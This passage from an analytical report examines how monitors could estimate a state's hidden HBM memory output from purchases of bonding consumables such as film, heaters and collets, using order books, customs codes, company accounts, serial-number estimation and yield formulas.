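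Underfill raises a further problem because packaging companies also put it beneath finished HBM stacks when they mount them next to a processor. According to 이, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC has asked suppliers to develop underfill for bumps only 5 micrometers high for this step. A state building AI chips from stacks it had imported years earlier would therefore still buy fine-gap underfill, even if it had never made a stack itself.

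Flux purchases are poor evidence of high-bandwidth memory output. Flux strips oxide from the solder so that the joints form properly, and a factory typically dips each die into a thin layer of it before placing the die. A 10-micrometer layer over each die comes to 15 cubic millimeters per 12-high stack, but flux in an open tray dries out and has to be thrown away, so a factory may buy several times what the dies pick up. Any factory that solders chips face down may also buy flux, whether or not it makes memory.

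Flux orders might also stop while production continues. Eitan describes two ways to remove the oxide without flux. Formic acid vapor can leave salt crystals, which the factory has to wash off before molding, while ASMPT's plasma method leaves only water vapor. ASMPT has an interest in making the acid seem worse, but a factory using either method would no longer need to buy flux.

A monitor can find out whether a factory uses film or compound by cutting open a finished stack. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes such a teardown of a 12-high Micron HBM3E stack from an Nvidia server. The firm used X-rays, cross-sections and electron microscopy to examine the bonding materials, the underfill chemistry and the way Micron had cut the dies. The same work on one CXMT stack would show whether to look for film and would replace the assumed die area and gap height with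 measured values. But the results would apply to the process CXMT used when it made that stack, which might be a year or more before the orders in question.

### Who makes the materials

Resonac, a Japanese chemical company formed from Showa Denko and Hitachi Chemical, is the most important maker of HBM film. MarketPublishers' *Global Non-Conductive Film for Semiconductor (HBM) Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) also names Henkel of Germany, NAMICS of Japan and WaferChem of Taiwan. (Chinese makers come up under local production.)

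Published figures for Resonac's share differ widely. In *先端半導体パッケージング技術開発を加速するオープンイノベーション戦略*, Resonac executive Hidenori Abe (2025) gives a 2024 share of 100% "for HBM", which seems to refer to film. Resonac gathered the market share data itself. Press reports have put its share of HBM film at roughly half.

The two figures might cover different years or define the market differently, and a company has reasons to define its market narrowly. If Resonac supplied everyone, its sales records would cover all HBM made with film. If it supplied half, a monitor who watched only Resonac would miss the other half, and a producer hiding its output would presumably buy from a supplier that nobody was watching.

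Bailey, in *Resonac to expand production capacity for semiconductor materials*, reports that Resonac plans to spend 15 billion yen to raise its capacity for film and heat-conducting sheets to between 3.5 and 5 times its earlier level, in steps from 2024. The company expected the market for AI chips to grow only 2.7-fold between 2022 and 2027. Film plants, like bonders, can stand idle, so the expansion is weak evidence of how much film customers have used. But it does mean a film shortage is unlikely to limit HBM output, at least for customers to whom Resonac can legally sell.

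Published shares for underfill and molding compound are less useful because they cover all kinds of chips. *Advanced Package Evaluation Platform through Collaboration* (Abe, 2024) ranks Resonac second worldwide in molding compound, apparently with 19% of the market, and the company seems to claim the same share of underfill. NAMICS and Henkel also make liquid underfills. Nobody appears to have published shares for the grades used in HBM.

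### How long the materials keep

The resin in the film slowly hardens before use, and eventually it won't flow properly under the bond head. Cold storage slows the hardening. Because hardening limits how much film a factory can sensibly stockpile, a monitor needs to know the storage temperature and shelf life.

Neither figure seems to be public for any HBM-grade film. Suppliers of specialized materials often give full data sheets only to customers. Packaging epoxies generally keep for about six months to a year in a refrigerator or freezer, depending on the product. A monitor could assume the same for HBM film until it gets a data sheet.

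A film's data sheet would normally give two time limits. The life of the sealed package in cold storage determines how old a stockpile can get. The working life after the film has warmed up is much shorter and affects waste. A line that runs in short bursts may have to throw away part of each roll it opens, so it would use more film per stack than a busy line with the same yields. The film formula would then overestimate the output of a factory at low utilization.

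Makers can also change the film's recipe to extend its shelf life, and the area and thickness on an order would not show the change. A monitor whose estimate assumes that old film is useless should test a sample from time to time.

### What a hybrid bonding line still buys

With hybrid bonding, the film area per stack falls to zero, and the factory doesn't need flux or underfill between the dies either.

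A hybrid bonding line needs different supplies. *세메스 "HBM5 이후 하이브리드 본딩 툴 본격 사용"* (권, 2026) describes a combined machine under development at SEMES, Samsung's equipment subsidiary. The machine treats the wafer surface with plasma, cleans it, bonds the dies and inspects the result, so a factory that ran it would buy process gases and cleaning chemicals. The factory also needs slurry and pads to polish the surfaces beforehand. The finished stack will probably still need molding compound around the outside.

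None of these would replace film as evidence of HBM output. DRAM plants already polish and clean every wafer many times while making the memory, so a few more steps at the end would hardly change their slurry orders. Separating HBM's use of these supplies from ordinary memory's may become even harder, because Ahmad and colleagues expect manufacturers to use hybrid bonding inside the DRAM die later this decade, joining a wafer of memory cells to a wafer of control circuits. Manufacturers would then use bonding supplies for ordinary memory as well as HBM.

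Resonac may eventually sell a more specific product. Abe's 2024 presentation includes a new polymer for hybrid bonding that lets chips stick to a wafer at 140 °C before the final joining. If HBM makers adopted something like it, a monitor could count it in much the same way as film, but there is no sign yet that they will.

The best remaining item may be the base die. Each stack has exactly one, however the factory joins the dies above it. Up to HBM3E, memory makers produced base dies on their own DRAM lines, so outsiders had no order to see. HBM4 base dies need a logic process, and Ahmad and colleagues report that SK hynix gets its base dies from TSMC. TSMC's shipments of these dies should therefore come close to the number of HBM4 stacks that SK hynix starts. Samsung and Micron make theirs in-house. CXMT's older generations of HBM don't need a logic process, so this count would be least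 available for CXMT, the producer that interests monitors most.

### How soon film will stop being useful

Samsung's plans matter most for film because Samsung uses film now and is preparing to buy many hybrid bonders. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Builds Hybrid Bonding Mass Production Line* (2026) cites a report in The Elec that the company is setting up a line of around 50 hybrid bonders at its Pyeongtaek campus, for logic chips as well as HBM. Installation should begin in late 2026.

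In July the order was still not final. Samsung wanted changes to the machines from its preferred supplier, Besi, which reportedly cost about $4.3 million each, roughly twice as much as competitors' machines. Samsung was also considering machines from SEMES and Hanwha Semitech. Chen's *Samsung accelerates HBM hybrid bonding line to meet Nvidia demand* reports a hybrid bonding line at another campus, Cheonan. It isn't clear whether Samsung is building lines at both campuses or has changed the location.

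Fifty machines are more than a pilot line needs. At the illustrative ten seconds per bond, they could place 158 million dies a year running nonstop, enough for 7.9 million 20-high stacks. If half the machines made HBM and ran at 50% utilization, they would produce about 2 million stacks a year, a large number for an estimate based on film to miss.

Samsung expects large-scale hybrid bonding around 2030, according to The Elec, while Weekly Post gives 2029. An earlier TrendForce article described a scenario in which half of all HBM would use hybrid bonding by 2028, which now looks much too early. Samsung's record in flash memory also suggests caution. Other manufacturers already use hybrid bonding there, but Ahmad and colleagues think Samsung is still years away from doing so in high volume.

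SK hynix is moving at least as slowly. Tom's Hardware mentions a reported order in March for one production system, worth about $15 million. In September, according to 헤럴드경제's *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (2026), the company still planned to wait until HBM5 to adopt hybrid bonding, and only if yield and product life were good enough. Hart (2026) reports in *SK Hynix HBM Faces Bonding Setback Amid Micron Strike* that SK hynix still had no hybrid-bonded samples on October 8. Hart also mentions a claim that Samsung had shipped some, but the generation, number of layers and customers are unconfirmed. SK hynix's timing matters less here because it doesn't use film.

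The delays all arose because hybrid bonding mainly offers thinner stacks and better cooling, and *삼성·SK, HBM향 하이브리드 본딩 도입 시점 두고 고심* (장, 2026) reports that the need for both has eased. *Hybrid Bonding Was HBM4's Headline Upgrade* (Zafar, 2026) adds that the companies are considering separate heat-dissipating parts as a stopgap. Stack height is probably the best sign of when the companies will switch to hybrid bonding. SK hynix presents it as the technology for 20 layers and above, according to *“HBM을 더 똑똑하게” 삼성 vs “더 높게” SK…핫칩스서 격돌* (권, 2026). But Tom's Hardware reports that the industry is discussing a height limit of 825 to 900 micrometers for 20-high stacks, which could postpone the switch again.

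Film will probably remain a fair guide to Samsung's HBM output through 2028, unless Samsung stops using it for a reason other than a switch to hybrid bonding. That could happen sooner than the switch. Digital Today reported in May 2026 that the industry was widely discussing an advanced form of MR-MUF for use alongside hybrid bonding, because of the cost of the new machines. If a film user adopted it, a monitor who watched only for deliveries of hybrid bonders would miss the change.

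During a gradual switch to hybrid bonding, film orders would still give a minimum for the number of stacks made. If a factory made a quarter of its stacks without film, an otherwise perfect count based on film would be a quarter too low, and the monitor could correct it by adding a separate estimate of the hybrid bonders' output. CXMT is several generations behind and, if it uses film now, might keep using it after Samsung has stopped. But it could take a different path, and it would have a reason to try hybrid bonding early if foreign film became hard to get.

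## Finding out what has been ordered

The supplier and the buyer both keep a record of every order for heaters or film, and a government may have one too if the goods cross a border or need an export license. The buyer's record would be the most useful, because the factory also knows how many parts it has in stock, but a state that is hiding its HBM output won't share it. A monitor therefore has to rely on suppliers' order books, export-license files, customs records and company accounts, listed here from most to least useful, and the most useful are also the hardest to get.

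### Suppliers' order books

An entry in an order book normally gives the customer, the delivery address, the part number, the quantity and the date. The part number distinguishes a bare ceramic nozzle from a complete heated assembly, even if the supplier calls both a "bond tool". If the supplier made the part for one customer's die, the number also identifies the die. The entry exists as soon as the customer places the order, so a monitor with direct access could have it within days.

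Suppliers keep their order books confidential. Without a treaty that makes them report, a monitor would need help from an intelligence service or from a government with legal powers over the supplier.

Bonder makers such as Hanmi sell parts for their own machines, and probably supply most of the heaters and tool holders, which have to fit the bond head and its electronics. They also install and service the machines, so they know where most of them are. A monitor with their sales and installation records could calculate how many heaters a factory buys per bonder, which roughly indicates how heavily the bonders are used.

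Independent toolmakers mostly sell the simpler parts that touch the die. Ipros' *Product Services* lists one Japanese toolmaker's range, which includes collets, electrodes for wire bonders and suction cups for handling wafers. Such a toolmaker may know only the dimensions of the die, not which machine will use the collet or what the chip is for.

As with film, the monitor needs the sales records of every important supplier of a part, because a factory could switch from the bonder maker's nozzles to cheaper ones from another toolmaker. A complete set of records should be easier to get for heaters than for collets.

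Even complete order books don't show what happens to parts after delivery. They may also omit parts that a bonder maker's engineers replace under a service contract, because the customer doesn't order those separately, so the monitor should also ask for records of service stock movements. It should ask for shipment records too, since customers can cancel orders or wait months for delivery.

### Export-license files

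An exporter applying for a license generally has to name the goods, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. The application comes before shipment, so it records an order as early as the exporter's order book does. The exporting country's government holds the application and rarely publishes it.

License files cover only goods that need a license. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the US rules of December 2024, which added some HBM production equipment to the items that need a license for any customer in China. Earlier rules already barred US companies from knowingly supplying almost any goods, in principle including rubber collets, to Chinese factories that make advanced chips.

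The 2024 rules also apply to some foreign-made chipmaking machines if they contain a chip made with US equipment. Unlike a bonder, a nozzle or collet contains no chips, so a toolmaker in Japan or Singapore could probably have sent one to China under those rules without creating a US license record.

Refusals make the files harder to interpret. US policy is to presume denial of licenses for advanced HBM itself. If officials treat bonder parts the same way, the files will contain requests but hardly any deliveries. A run of refused applications for heaters would suggest that a factory wanted them, but the factory might have bought them elsewhere or gone without.

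The buyer's name may also be false. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei, the chip manufacturer SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and other Chinese firms had deceived exporters by using shell companies and partner firms to get US equipment and components. The US licensing office has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it depends on exporters to check their own customers.

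### Customs records

Customs offices record shipments whether or not the goods need a license. The full declarations name the importer and describe the goods, but governments usually publish only monthly totals by product code and country, a month or two late.

The codes come from the Harmonized System, an international classification, and their first six digits are the same in all participating countries. Parts and accessories for chipmaking machines share the code 8486.90, which is a very mixed category. U.S. Customs and Border Protection has used it for a subassembly of a machine that prints circuit patterns on wafers, a polishing jig (*The tariff classification of a wafer polishing mounting jig from Japan*, 2025) and a protective case for photomasks (*Classification of a Reticle Pod*, 2009).

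The agency doesn't seem to have published a ruling on collets. Not every bonder part belongs in 8486.90, because the system's general notes place ceramic machine parts in the chapter on ceramics and soft rubber parts in the chapter on rubber. The table's codes for nozzles, rubber tips, heaters and materials are therefore likely classifications based on the general rules, and customs officers in different countries may disagree about them.

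| Item | Likely code | Other goods under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Complete TC bonder | 8486.40 or 8486.20 | Other machines for assembling or making chips |
| Bond-head assembly, tool holder, metal collet or ejector needle | 8486.90 | Parts for every kind of chipmaking machine |
| Pulse heater shipped on its own | 8516.80 or 8486.90 | Electric heating elements of all kinds |
| Bare ceramic nozzle | 6909 | Technical and laboratory ceramics |
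| Rubber collet tip | 4016 | Seals, mats and other rubber goods |
| Adhesive film | 3919.90, 3920.99 or 3506.91 | Plastic tapes, plastic films and glues |
| Epoxy molding compound | 3907.30 | Epoxy resins of all kinds |

Film is hard to classify because code 3919 covers plastics that are sticky at room temperature, and film for HBM may need gentle heat before it sticks. Two suppliers could reasonably declare similar films under different codes.

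The tariff code for whole bonders is also uncertain. Wove's *die bonder machine semiconductor assembly*, a page from a seller of tariff software, puts them under 8486.40.0020, which U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2024) describes as covering machines for assembling semiconductor devices. But in *The tariff classification of an automatic dicing saw from Japan* (2026), the agency put a saw under the manufacturing code 8486.20 even though the importer called it packaging equipment, so a monitor looking for bonders should check both codes.

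Wove also warns that general-purpose bonders belong outside heading 8486. Parts for those machines could fall under US code 8479.90.95, which covers parts of machines not listed elsewhere. A database that reproduces U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Protest 3901-98-100059; MCR Die Sets* (1999) also lists US imports under this code at $247.1 million a month as of April 2026, or about $3 billion a year.

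The 7 million stacks that AI Frontiers expects from China in 2026 would take 56 million bonds if they were 8-high. At Watlow's mean heater life, those bonds would use up about 122 heaters. At an invented price of $5,000 each, the year's supply would cost $610,000, or about 0.02% of US imports under this one code. A 1% change in a single month's imports would equal the cost of four years' supply of heaters.

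This comparison sets Chinese heaters against an American total, but heaters would stand out only if the Chinese totals were thousands of times smaller. Published customs totals are therefore practically useless for counting bonder parts. Individual declarations are much better, because a monitor can search them for an importer's name or a part description. They still don't cover heaters that arrive inside new bonders or parts made in the customer's own country.

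### Company accounts and the case of Micro-Mechanics

Micro-Mechanics, founded in Singapore in 1983, has to publish accounts because its shares trade on the Singapore Exchange. It makes consumable tools for assembling and testing chips, and parts for wafer-processing machines. TheFinance.sg's *why buy micro mechanics* (2017), an investor's blog post, describes the tools as mainly for die attach (fixing a die to its base), wire bonding and encapsulation. The company is also developing new rubbery materials for advanced packaging, possibly including materials for collet tips for thin dies.

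Micro-Mechanics (2026) reported more than 600 customers and sales of 75.5 million Singapore dollars (S$) for the year to June 2026, including S$60.4 million of consumable tools. Its *Condensed Interim Financial Statements* (2026) give a breakdown by country for the first nine months of that year.

| Customer's location | Sales, July 2025 to March 2026 (S$ million) | Share | Change from a year earlier |
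|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.8 | 34.8% | +25.2% |
| United States | 11.2 | 20.8% | +4.0% |
| Malaysia | 9.7 | 18.0% | +6.9% |
| Singapore | 4.5 | 8.4% | +2.9% |
| Philippines | 2.9 | 5.4% | +23.9% |
| Taiwan | 2.9 | 5.3% | −0.4% |
| Others | 3.9 | 7.3% | −2.1% |

The 25% rise in China is not good evidence of growing HBM production, because the table has no separate line for South Korea, where SK hynix and Samsung are based. Micro-Mechanics' *Business Overview* also lists neither a factory nor a direct sales presence in South Korea.

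According to Micro-Mechanics' *Annual Report Financial Year 2024* (2024), all the countries it didn't list separately, South Korea among them, accounted for 0.7% of sales, or about S$0.4 million. If the home of the two biggest HBM makers buys so little, the company's total sales can't say much about HBM. (Korean factories might buy its tools through other countries, but the accounts wouldn't show that either.)

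The rise in Chinese sales also looks smaller from one quarter to the next. Micro-Mechanics' *First Quarter Results Financial Statement And Related Announcement* (2025) gives Chinese sales of S$6.1 million for July to September 2025, so the next two quarters must have averaged about S$6.3 million. The yuan rose against the Singapore dollar over the nine months, which may explain some of the growth.

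Tool sales show one small sign of following production. Micro-Mechanics' sales of consumable tools fell 3.2% from the last quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, which the company attributes to lower industry production around the Lunar New Year. Year on year, however, worldwide chip sales rose 61.8% in February 2026, while the company's consumable sales rose only 20.9% in the first quarter. Chip prices probably explain much of the gap, since a collet makes the same number of picks whether the chips are cheap or expensive.

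The accounts combine all products and customers, so they give no part numbers or quantities. No customer accounted for more than 10% of sales in the nine months, so the largest bought less than S$5.4 million of goods. The country figures can also be wrong, as the company had to correct some that it had misattributed between Malaysia and Taiwan. The company records sales when it invoices the goods, and in March 2026 it was holding extra stock to fill a backlog of orders.

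Micro-Mechanics typically publishes its results in October, January, May and August, according to its *FAQs*. It published its April to June 2026 results on August 26, so any sale made on April 1 became public almost five months later, and only as part of a total.

One of the company's five factories is in Suzhou, China. When it sells a collet to a Chinese chipmaker, the collet doesn't cross a border, so there is no customs record of the sale and probably no export license. The company's accounts include the sale because they sort sales by the customer's location. But they don't give the share of the S$18.8 million that came from Suzhou, so public figures don't show how much of it customs data would miss. A monitor with access to the parent company's internal records in Singapore might find out, if Chinese law let the subsidiary share them.

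This gap will probably grow. Micro-Mechanics plans to expand its operations in China and Malaysia, and says geopolitics is pushing the industry toward local supply chains. Parts made by Chinese-owned companies will be even harder to trace, because those companies have no foreign parent to ask.

### Resellers, repair shops and third countries

If a distributor buys collets for ten factories, the toolmaker's order book will show only the distributor's name. Officials have faced the same problem with memory itself. According to CSIS, the December 2024 rules require exporters of the older HBM that China may still buy to sell it directly to the user, not to a distributor. A monitor could ask for the same rule for heaters and nozzles.

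Purchases through third countries are harder to catch. A few dozen heaters would fit in a few boxes, and an extra order of that size from Malaysia, for example, wouldn't look strange because many packaging plants there need bonder parts.

Analysts sometimes detect transshipment by comparing one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports. That may work for cargoes worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but a year's supply of heaters is worth far less than the normal mismatch between two countries' statistics.

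When a buyer resells parts within the same country, the monitor credits the wrong factory but the national total is unchanged. Resale across a border makes the estimate too high for one country and too low for the other, so a state with hidden production would prefer this kind.

Repair can also make output higher than orders for new parts suggest. A workshop may be able to regrind a worn nozzle, put a new tip on a collet or rebuild a bond head with parts from a scrapped machine. If half of all nozzles got one regrind that restored their full life, each new nozzle would provide an average of 1.5 service lives, and a monitor who counted only new ones would underestimate output by a third.

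Some of this can be recovered if suppliers ask for the worn part back before they send a new one. A returned heater with the right serial number and signs of heavy use is good evidence that someone used it, though it doesn't prove where. Bonder makers might accept this rule because they want to study failures anyway.

### What serial numbers can add

If a supplier won't disclose its output, an analyst may still be able to work out how many parts it has made from their serial numbers. In the best-known example, the Economic Warfare Division of the US embassy in London began studying markings on captured German equipment in early 1943. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how the work began with about 2,000 tires and then moved on to tanks. German manufacturers had numbered the parts to trace defects and manage spares.

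Conventional intelligence estimated that Germany produced 1,550 tanks in June 1941. The estimate from serial numbers was 244, and German records later showed 271. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) reports a serial-number estimate of 327 for August 1942, when the true figure was 342. The serial-number estimate for June 1940 was less accurate, at 169 against a true 122, but the conventional estimate for that month was 1,000.

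The textbook version of the method needs only the highest serial number seen, m, and the number of parts seen, k. The estimated total is

N ≈ m + m/k − 1

*The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) explains the formula through the gaps between the numbers. If k parts have been observed and the highest number is m, then m − k numbers below it are unseen, an average of (m − k)/k per gap. The estimate assumes one more gap of that average size above m.

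Suppose a monitor finds five nozzles of the same type, numbered 112, 305, 467, 621 and 850. The average gap contains (850 − 5)/5 = 169 unseen nozzles, so the estimated total is 850 + 169 = 1,019. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (2018) gives the variance of this estimator as (N − k)(N + 1)/(k(k + 2)), which makes the standard error about 172.

The true total could exceed the estimate by more than it could fall short of it, because it can't be less than 850. If every total is treated as equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian approach that Simon sets out gives about a 5% chance that the supplier has made more than 1,800.

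A monitor usually wants to know how many parts a supplier made in a year, which is harder to estimate. Suppose a second sample of five, drawn later from all the nozzles made by then, has a highest number of 1,400. The new estimate is 1,679, so the supplier seems to have made 660 between the two samples. But the errors in the two estimates combine, and the standard error of the difference is about 331. Manufacture dates on the parts would help a lot.

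The formula depends on several conditions:

- **The numbers run in one unbroken series from 1.** Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive a version for an unknown starting number. It multiplies the difference between the highest and lowest numbers by (k + 1)/(k − 1) and subtracts 1, which gives 1,106 for the five nozzles. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) extends the method to several factories.
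- **The supplier uses every number.** German tank makers got blocks of 100 numbers and often left the end of a block unused. The analysts noticed this because 42% of the Mark II numbers they had fell in the first quarter of a block and only 10% in the last, and they corrected for it.
- **Every part is equally likely to turn up.** This was doubtful for captured tanks, as *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022) points out, although the estimates turned out well. Aircraft tires made up almost 60% of the first tire sample but only 15% of production, because so many came from planes shot down over Britain. Worn nozzles from a scrap dealer would be older than average, so the estimate would be too low.

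With HBM, a nozzle maker's serial numbers may cover customers in a dozen countries. The wartime analysts didn't have this problem, because all German tanks went to German forces or their allies. The method works best if the supplier gives a separate series to a part that only one factory can use, such as a nozzle cut to the size of CXMT's die.

The monitor would also have to find the serial numbers, which might come from returned parts, seized shipments, photographs in resale listings or repair records. During the Second World War, about three quarters of the markings in the first study of German motor vehicles came from captured documents. A supplier that knew about the method could defeat it by switching to random serial numbers. The Germans replaced tank makers' names with codes after 1940, but Krupp filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped the code on them, which helped the analysts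 break it.

The wartime work on tank wheels is the closest precedent for estimating output from wear parts. Each Panther tank had 48 rubber-tired wheels, and each tire carried the number of the mold that shaped it. From two captured tanks, the analysts estimated how many molds the tire makers had. They asked British manufacturers how much a mold could produce, subtracted a share of the wheels for replacements, and estimated that 270 new tanks were built in February 1944. The true figure was 276. The estimate assumed that the molds were running at capacity, so the close match may be partly luck.

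A monitor could likewise ask friendly manufacturers, since Micron or SK hynix must know how long their own nozzles last. But the wartime analysts subtracted spare parts from the count to find the number of new tanks, whereas a monitor would subtract the heaters fitted to new bonders to find the number of replacements.

A correct count of parts can also mislead. Ruggles and Brodie report that markings on components of the V-1 flying bomb pointed to sharply rising production, which didn't fit the number of launches. The analysts learned only later that German factories had made the components, but a shortage of sheet metal had kept them from assembling the bombs at the same rate.

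## Calculating stacks from orders

A monitor that has found the orders can convert them into stacks with one formula:

S = hL(O + C − ΔI)/b

The bracket is the number of parts that factories used up during the year, which equals the number delivered from abroad (O) plus the number of copies made at home (C), minus the rise in the stock of unused spares (ΔI). Multiplying the bracket by L, the number of bonds each part lasts, gives the total number of bonds made. A share h of those bonds went into HBM, and dividing that share by b, the number of bonds used per good stack, gives S, the number of good stacks.

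The matching formula for film needs no part life:

S = h(O + C − ΔI)/a

Here O, C and ΔI are areas, h is the share of the film that goes into HBM, and a is the area a factory has to buy for each good stack, including offcuts.

The formula for parts sets a year's replacements equal to that year's wear. On a new line, replacements lag slightly behind wear because the machines arrive with unworn heaters, but the error is small after a full year of steady production. If heaters mostly fail from old age, a line with four bond heads that uses up about 26 heaters' worth of life in its first year would order about two heaters fewer than that.

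### A million stacks a year

Suppose a factory makes 1 million 12-high stacks a year with the film process. If nothing fails, that takes 12 million bonds. Suppose also that the factory makes only HBM, buys all its parts abroad and keeps its stock constant, so h = 1 and both C and ΔI are zero. The table shows what it would use.

| Item | Life, or film per die | Used for 12 million bonds |
|---|---|---|
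| Heater (Watlow's test) | 460,000 bonds | 26 |
| Heater (assumed range) | 200,000 to 2 million bonds | 60 to 6 |
| Tool holder, weak design (Besi) | 30,000 bonds | 400 |
| Tool holder, strong design (Besi) | 2 million bonds | 6 |
| Nozzle (assumed range) | 50,000 to 1 million bonds | 240 to 12 |
| Collet (assumed range) | 2,000 to 200,000 picks | 6,000 to 60 |
| Film, 121 mm² dies | 141 mm² | 1,700 m² |
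| Film, 100 mm² dies | 115 mm² | 1,380 m² |

The smaller die size comes from *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), which gives the density of SK hynix's HBM3 as 0.16 gigabits per square millimeter. At that density, a 16-gigabit die measures 100 square millimeters. Film use falls by 19% with the smaller die, but this only shows how much die size matters, because SK hynix doesn't use film. The collet figures leave out picks of dies that the machine then rejects.

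The same 12 million bonds could also make 1.5 million 8-high stacks or 750,000 16-high ones. The HBM4 standard allows anything from 4-high to 16-high, as Eitan notes, so a monitor who doesn't know the height can't be sure of the number of stacks. But 12 million 24-gigabit dies hold 36 million gigabytes however the factory stacks them, and an estimate in gigabytes may be more useful to someone who wants to know how many AI chips the memory can supply.

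### How yield enters

One bad bond can ruin a whole stack. If each bond succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the share of n-high stacks with no bad bond is qⁿ. At 99.8% per bond, 97.6% of 12-high stacks are good. At 99%, only 89% are. (Patel and colleagues give 87% for the second case, which seems to be a small slip, since 0.99¹² is 0.886.)

They also warn that actual losses grow faster with height than this formula suggests, because defects can add up. A slight tilt that does no harm in the third layer may be too much by the tenth. Estimating a factory's 12-high yield from its 8-high yield therefore gives too high a figure, even after adjusting for the four extra bonds.

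The number of bonds per good stack depends on when the factory notices a failure. If it finds bad stacks only in the final test, it spends all twelve bonds on each of them, so b = n/qⁿ. If it inspects every bond and abandons a stack at the first failure, it saves the rest:

b = (1 − qⁿ)/((1 − q)qⁿ)

| Success per bond | Good 12-high stacks | b, failures found at the end | b, stack abandoned at first failure | Heaters per million good stacks |
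|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 12.0 | 12.0 | 26 |
| 99.8% | 97.6% | 12.3 | 12.2 | 26 to 27 |
| 99% | 88.6% | 13.5 | 12.8 | 28 to 29 |

So even a fairly poor bonding process adds only two or three heaters to the year's order. Yield has a much larger effect on film, because the two formulas include different losses. A die that fails its test on the wafer usually still uses film, but no bonder picks it up. Losses before stacking (the "front end") therefore belong in a but not in b, while losses during and after stacking (the "back end") belong in both.

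Press reports usually give one overall yield, and a monitor who puts it into the formula for b can get a badly wrong result. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, cites a Reuters report that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable in October 2026, against around 70% at SK hynix. The only available split of CXMT's figure comes from HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a short news item that gives 30% for the front end and 70% for the back end. Its wording is garbled and says the back end *raises* the yield by 70%. Its source probably meant a back-end yield of 70%, since 30% times 70% is 21%, which fits the item's overall figure of 20%.

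The same item describes CXMT's stacks as 8-high. With a back-end yield of 70%, b would be 8/0.7, or about 11.4 bonds per good stack. A monitor who divided by the overall yield of 20% instead would get 40 bonds and underestimate CXMT's output by a factor of 3.5. The overall yield is the right one for film. If CXMT uses film and its dies are the size of Samsung's, each good stack would take about 5,400 square millimeters of it, nearly four times as much as if both yields were 90%.

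CXMT's yield may also be changing quickly. In December 2026, 장 (2026) reported an analysis in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* that CXMT had begun mass production of HBM3E with a yield of 40%. Better stacking alone couldn't have produced that rise, because if only 30% of dies are good, even perfect stacking would give a total yield of 30%. If the front end accounts for all of the improvement, film per good stack has fallen by almost half since October, while bonds per good stack have stayed the same. The two reports may define yield differently, though, so six weeks of apparent progress is weak evidence that yield has improved.

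The same method gives a range for SK hynix's 70% yield. Each good 12-high stack takes between 12 bonds, if all the losses occur in the front end, and 17.1, if they all occur in the back end. Patel and colleagues think the front end is the bigger problem for HBM makers generally, which suggests a figure in the lower part of that range.

### Working back from an order

Now suppose the monitor sees only that a factory received 26 heaters in a year. It doesn't know that the factory made a million stacks. It still assumes level stocks and no local copies, but it has to guess the rest:

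- L is between 200,000 and 2 million bonds, the assumed range for heaters.
- h is between 50% and 100%, because the factory might also bond other products.
- b is between 12 and 17.1, the bounds from SK hynix's yield.

The most extreme combinations of guesses give 150,000 and 4.3 million stacks, but the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A fairer method treats each range as covering 90% of the possibilities, measures errors as ratios instead of differences, and combines them by adding their squares, treating them as independent. The central estimate is then about 810,000 stacks, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.9 million, a factor of 3.5 in each direction.

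The table shows how much each source of error contributes. "Chance" is the error that would remain even if the monitor knew L, h and b exactly, because 26 heaters don't all last for the average number of bonds.

| Source of error | Error from this source alone | Total error if the monitor removed this source |
|---|---|---|
| Part life, L | Factor of 3.2 | Factor of 1.7 |
| Share going into HBM, h | Factor of 1.4 | Factor of 3.3 |
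| Chance, with 26 heaters | Factor of 1.4 | Factor of 3.4 |
| Bonds per good stack, b | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 3.5 |

If the part life were known and fell near the middle of its assumed range, the estimate would narrow to roughly 490,000 to 1.3 million stacks. Knowing any one of the other inputs would hardly narrow it.

Chance matters most when the factory buys few parts. If heaters fail at random, regardless of age, the standard error on a count of N heaters is √N. For 26 heaters that is about 5, or 20%. For the 6 heaters that a factory would need at 2 million bonds each, it is 41%, and for 400 tool holders it is 5%. If heaters mostly wear out with age, the error is smaller. For 26 heaters it is 7% with a Weibull shape of β = 3. A bad production batch can make several heaters fail together, which makes the error larger than √N.

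A longer record reduces chance error. Over four years the factory would use about 104 heaters, and the chance error would fall from 20% to 10%. But the total error would fall only from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 3.4, because the monitor would multiply all 104 heaters by the same uncertain part life. If the true life is twice the assumed one, the estimate will be half the true output, however many years of orders the monitor collects.

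Lin's figure of 460,000 is an average over an unstated number of test heaters, so it has some sampling error. If Watlow tested ten, that error would be 11% with β = 3, or 32% if the heaters failed at random. Both are small compared with the uncertainty about whether a heater in a bonder lasts as long as one cycled to 700 °C in a laboratory.

Part life cancels out when the monitor compares one year with another. Suppose the factory receives 26 heaters one year and 52 the next. If the heaters, the process and the mix of products haven't changed, output has roughly doubled, whatever L is. Allowing for chance, the 90% range for the ratio of the second year's output to the first's is 1.3 to 3.0 if heaters fail at random, and 1.7 to 2.3 if β = 3. The monitor can therefore estimate growth much better than the level of output. If it learns the true output for one year, for example from an inspection,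 it can calculate L/b for that line and use it for later years.

The same calculation is hardly worth doing for collets. An order for 600 collets, each lasting 2,000 to 200,000 picks, could be enough for anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million stacks.

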